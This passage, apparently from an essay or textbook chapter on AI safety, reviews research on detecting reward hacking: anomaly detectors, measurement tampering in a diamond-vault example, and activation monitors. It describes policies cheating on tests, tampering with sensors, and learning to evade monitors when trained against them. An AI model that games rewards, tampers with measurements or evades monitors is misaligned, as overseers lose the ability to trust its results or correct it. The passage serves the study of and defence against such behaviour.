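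Small samples make this kind of monitoring harder. Suppose a person labels 100 attempts before training and 100 afterward, and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14 to 25 percent. The margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, as large as the rise.

### Sudden changes and anomaly detectors

Regular measurements help less when exploitation appears abruptly, as it can when agents become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of increasing capability on faulty hand-written rewards. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward, and in some cases the change was abrupt. One simulation rewarded a high average speed for all the cars near a highway entrance, although the aim was short journeys. Policies with small networks let the cars they controlled merge. Above a certain network size, the policy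 held a car back on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the cars on the ramp stuck. Results from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

The researchers proposed comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and raising an alarm if they differ too much. Their detectors worked much better in some settings than in others. A policy that has found a better method will also differ from the trusted one, and so may set off a false alarm. Disagreement within an ensemble, another possible alarm, has the same weakness.

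*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors and tests them on Atari games, simulated robots and other environments. One detector flags an abnormal ratio of proxy to true reward, and another flags a falling correlation between the two. The rest flag odd patterns in the reward signal, unusual sequences of actions, impossibly high scores and attempts to access the reward program. Three experts labeled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3 percent contained reward hacking. The combined system's alarms were correct 78.4 percent of the time (its *precision*), and it caught 81.7 percent of the hacked episodes (its *recall*).

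These figures imply about 375 correct alarms, 103 false alarms and 84 missed cases. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common hacking is. The system raised a false alarm on about 6 percent of honest episodes. If only 1 percent of episodes involved hacking and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in eight would be correct.

The design makes the results look more useful than they are. Two of the six detectors need the true reward, and removing either one hurt performance more than removing any of the other four. Designers who could measure the true reward in every episode would hardly need a detector. Shihab and colleagues also chose the alarm thresholds using the same labeled episodes, though they used cross-validation, which limits the bias. The detectors themselves labeled the remaining 13,091 episodes, and the researchers rightly treat those results as exploratory.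 A general anomaly detector that they trained on normal episodes for comparison may give a more realistic estimate, with a precision of 72.4 percent and a recall of 67.1 percent.

Researchers can also look for early warnings by asking a language model questions. At each stage of the coding experiment, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers. Before the model cheated often, it got better first at judging correctness, then at predicting whether programs would pass the tests, and then at describing exploits. Versions that rarely cheated but whose answers got high grades later became frequent cheaters.

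The model's answers to these questions revealed more than the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. But the answers measure an ability, and a model can also use its knowledge of the tests to write better programs. When the researchers based the reward on the complete tests, visible cheating fell but the ability remained, and cheating quickly returned when they switched back. A robot policy that outputs only motor commands can't answer such questions.

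### Reviewing the highest scores

People can watch only a small share of a trained policy's rollouts, and those with the highest scores are a good place to start. About 17 percent of the 20,992 drawer attempts were wrong-drawer failures, so a random sample of 16 would contain about three. Among the attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 of the top 16 and 156 of the top 256 were wrong-drawer failures, so a reviewer who started there could have found the problem within minutes.

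Reviewing the highest-scoring rollouts works when exploits score higher than real successes. Exploits that score slightly lower can also spread at first, and in that case the highest-scoring rollouts may all be real successes. A reviewer therefore needs to check some randomly chosen rollouts as well.

### Are the readings good because the outcome is good?

Human review fails when every available view looks right. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for systems with several sensors. *Measurement tampering* means manipulating several measurements so that they indicate success when the outcome is bad. If a camera, a touch sensor and a scale under the tray all indicate that the cup is in place, the problem is to determine whether they do so because the cup is there or because the robot has interfered with all three.

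Detecting exploitation is closely related to *eliciting latent knowledge*, a problem Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. An AI that can predict what the camera will show after such a theft probably represents the theft somewhere in its network. Designers would like to train the AI to report whether the diamond is there, but it could instead learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe. The two answers agree in every case that people can check, so labels from those cases can't distinguish them.

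Roger and colleagues built four collections of text examples to test this. In the simplest, short programs manipulate a simulated vault, and three measurements check whether it contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and something with the word "Diamond" in its description. In one example of tampering, the program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and rewrites the other two checks so that they always pass.

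Each collection has a trusted part, where the measurements are known to be right, and an untrusted part, where they may be wrong. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for a way to use its internal representation to tell real successes from fake ones. They could not use the true outcomes from the untrusted part, just as designers could not in practice.

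One of the researchers' better methods relies on tampering that only partly succeeds. If the camera and the touch sensor indicate a cup but the scale doesn't, at least one of them is probably wrong. The researchers train a simple classifier to recognize the model's representation in such cases, then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree. If complete tampering resembles partial tampering in the model's representation, the classifier will detect it.

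In the vault programs, four methods beat simple baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a classifier trained on the true outcomes. In stories about an AI that has to earn a profit and may deceive its auditors, looking for evidence of tampering worked best but was still far from perfect. In a collection of computer functions that might pass their tests without being correct, the baselines did better than the new methods. That collection contains no failed attempts at tampering that leave strong evidence, so the method that looks for such evidence had little to learn from.

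The researchers wrote the examples of tampering into fixed datasets, so no agent had learned to tamper. An agent under training might learn to avoid the partial failures that reveal tampering.

### Reading a policy's activations

More recent detectors apply the same idea to the policy itself by reading a language model's activations while it writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two versions of each of three small models, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They passed the activations of both versions through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations into a limited number of active features, and trained a simple classifier to tell the versions apart.

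The researchers then tested the detector on models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Measured against verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. But the detector learned to identify which version of the model had produced an activation, so it may partly recognize the training data rather than cheating. The models had also learned reward hacking from examples, not by finding exploits through reinforcement learning.

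Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested a harder case, in which designers must build the detector before the model has ever cheated. They started with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever cheated on a set of programming problems with flawed tests. Another language model wrote examples of cheating, of considering a trick but rejecting it, and of honest work. The researchers ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and trained a small network to recognize cheating from the resulting activations. They then applied this monitor, unchanged, to a version of the model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

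The monitor separated cheating passages from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. In a set of 553 responses, it flagged every cheating answer and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, including one response that settled on a trick but ended before producing any code. The AUROC excludes passages in which the model only considered cheating, which are probably among the hardest to classify. The researchers also knew the three possible tricks in advance and used examples of them to train the monitor. The result is strong evidence that a detector can keep working through one round of training, but it covers only one model, one environment and three known exploits.

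### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

If designers subtract the monitor's alarms from the reward, the monitor becomes another learned module whose errors the policy can exploit. Suppose a monitor recognizes 99 percent of the cup robot's placemat rollouts, and the designers give those rollouts no reward. The missed 1 percent make up 0.02 percent of the starting policy's rollouts, but they still score 0.95, while successes score 0.90. By the reweighting formula, at β = 0.005 the missed rollouts would grow to about 99 percent of all rollouts. The monitor would then raise almost no alarms, although nearly every rollout was an exploit.

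In one of the two training methods they compared, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their monitor to reduce the reward for flagged passages and gave heavily flagged answers no reward for passing the tests. Cheating stayed near zero in all three runs, even when they doubled the amount of training, and the models solved more problems honestly than models trained without a monitor. A much simpler detector worked about as well. When the researchers ran known examples of cheating through the trained models, their monitor still recognized nearly all of them.

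In the other version, they added the monitor's score directly to the training objective, so that training could calculate how to change the model's activations to lower the score. By the end, the monitor no longer flagged known examples of cheating, probably because such updates can lower the score by changing how the model represents cheating without making it cheat less. When the score only reduces the reward, training can't calculate these changes directly, so the model has to produce a successful evasion before training can reinforce it. That makes evasion harder to learn but still possible, and the researchers leave open whether the monitor would keep working through much longer training.

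Designers can also act on a monitor's alarms without training on them. When the monitor's score rose above 0.5, Ustaomeroglu and Qu adjusted the model's activations as it generated its response. On 64 problems, detected cheating fell from 37.5 percent to zero. The model still solved all twelve problems it had previously solved honestly, but more of its responses ended without an answer.

Another precaution is to train against one monitor and check the result with another, but this can also fail. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post from Aether Research, reports that training a small language model against one monitor sometimes made others less reliable, in experiments with one model and one environment. Using a held-out monitor to choose among finished policies can also make its check less reliable. If designers train ten policies and keep the one with the fewest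 alarms, they may pick the one whose exploits the monitor misses.
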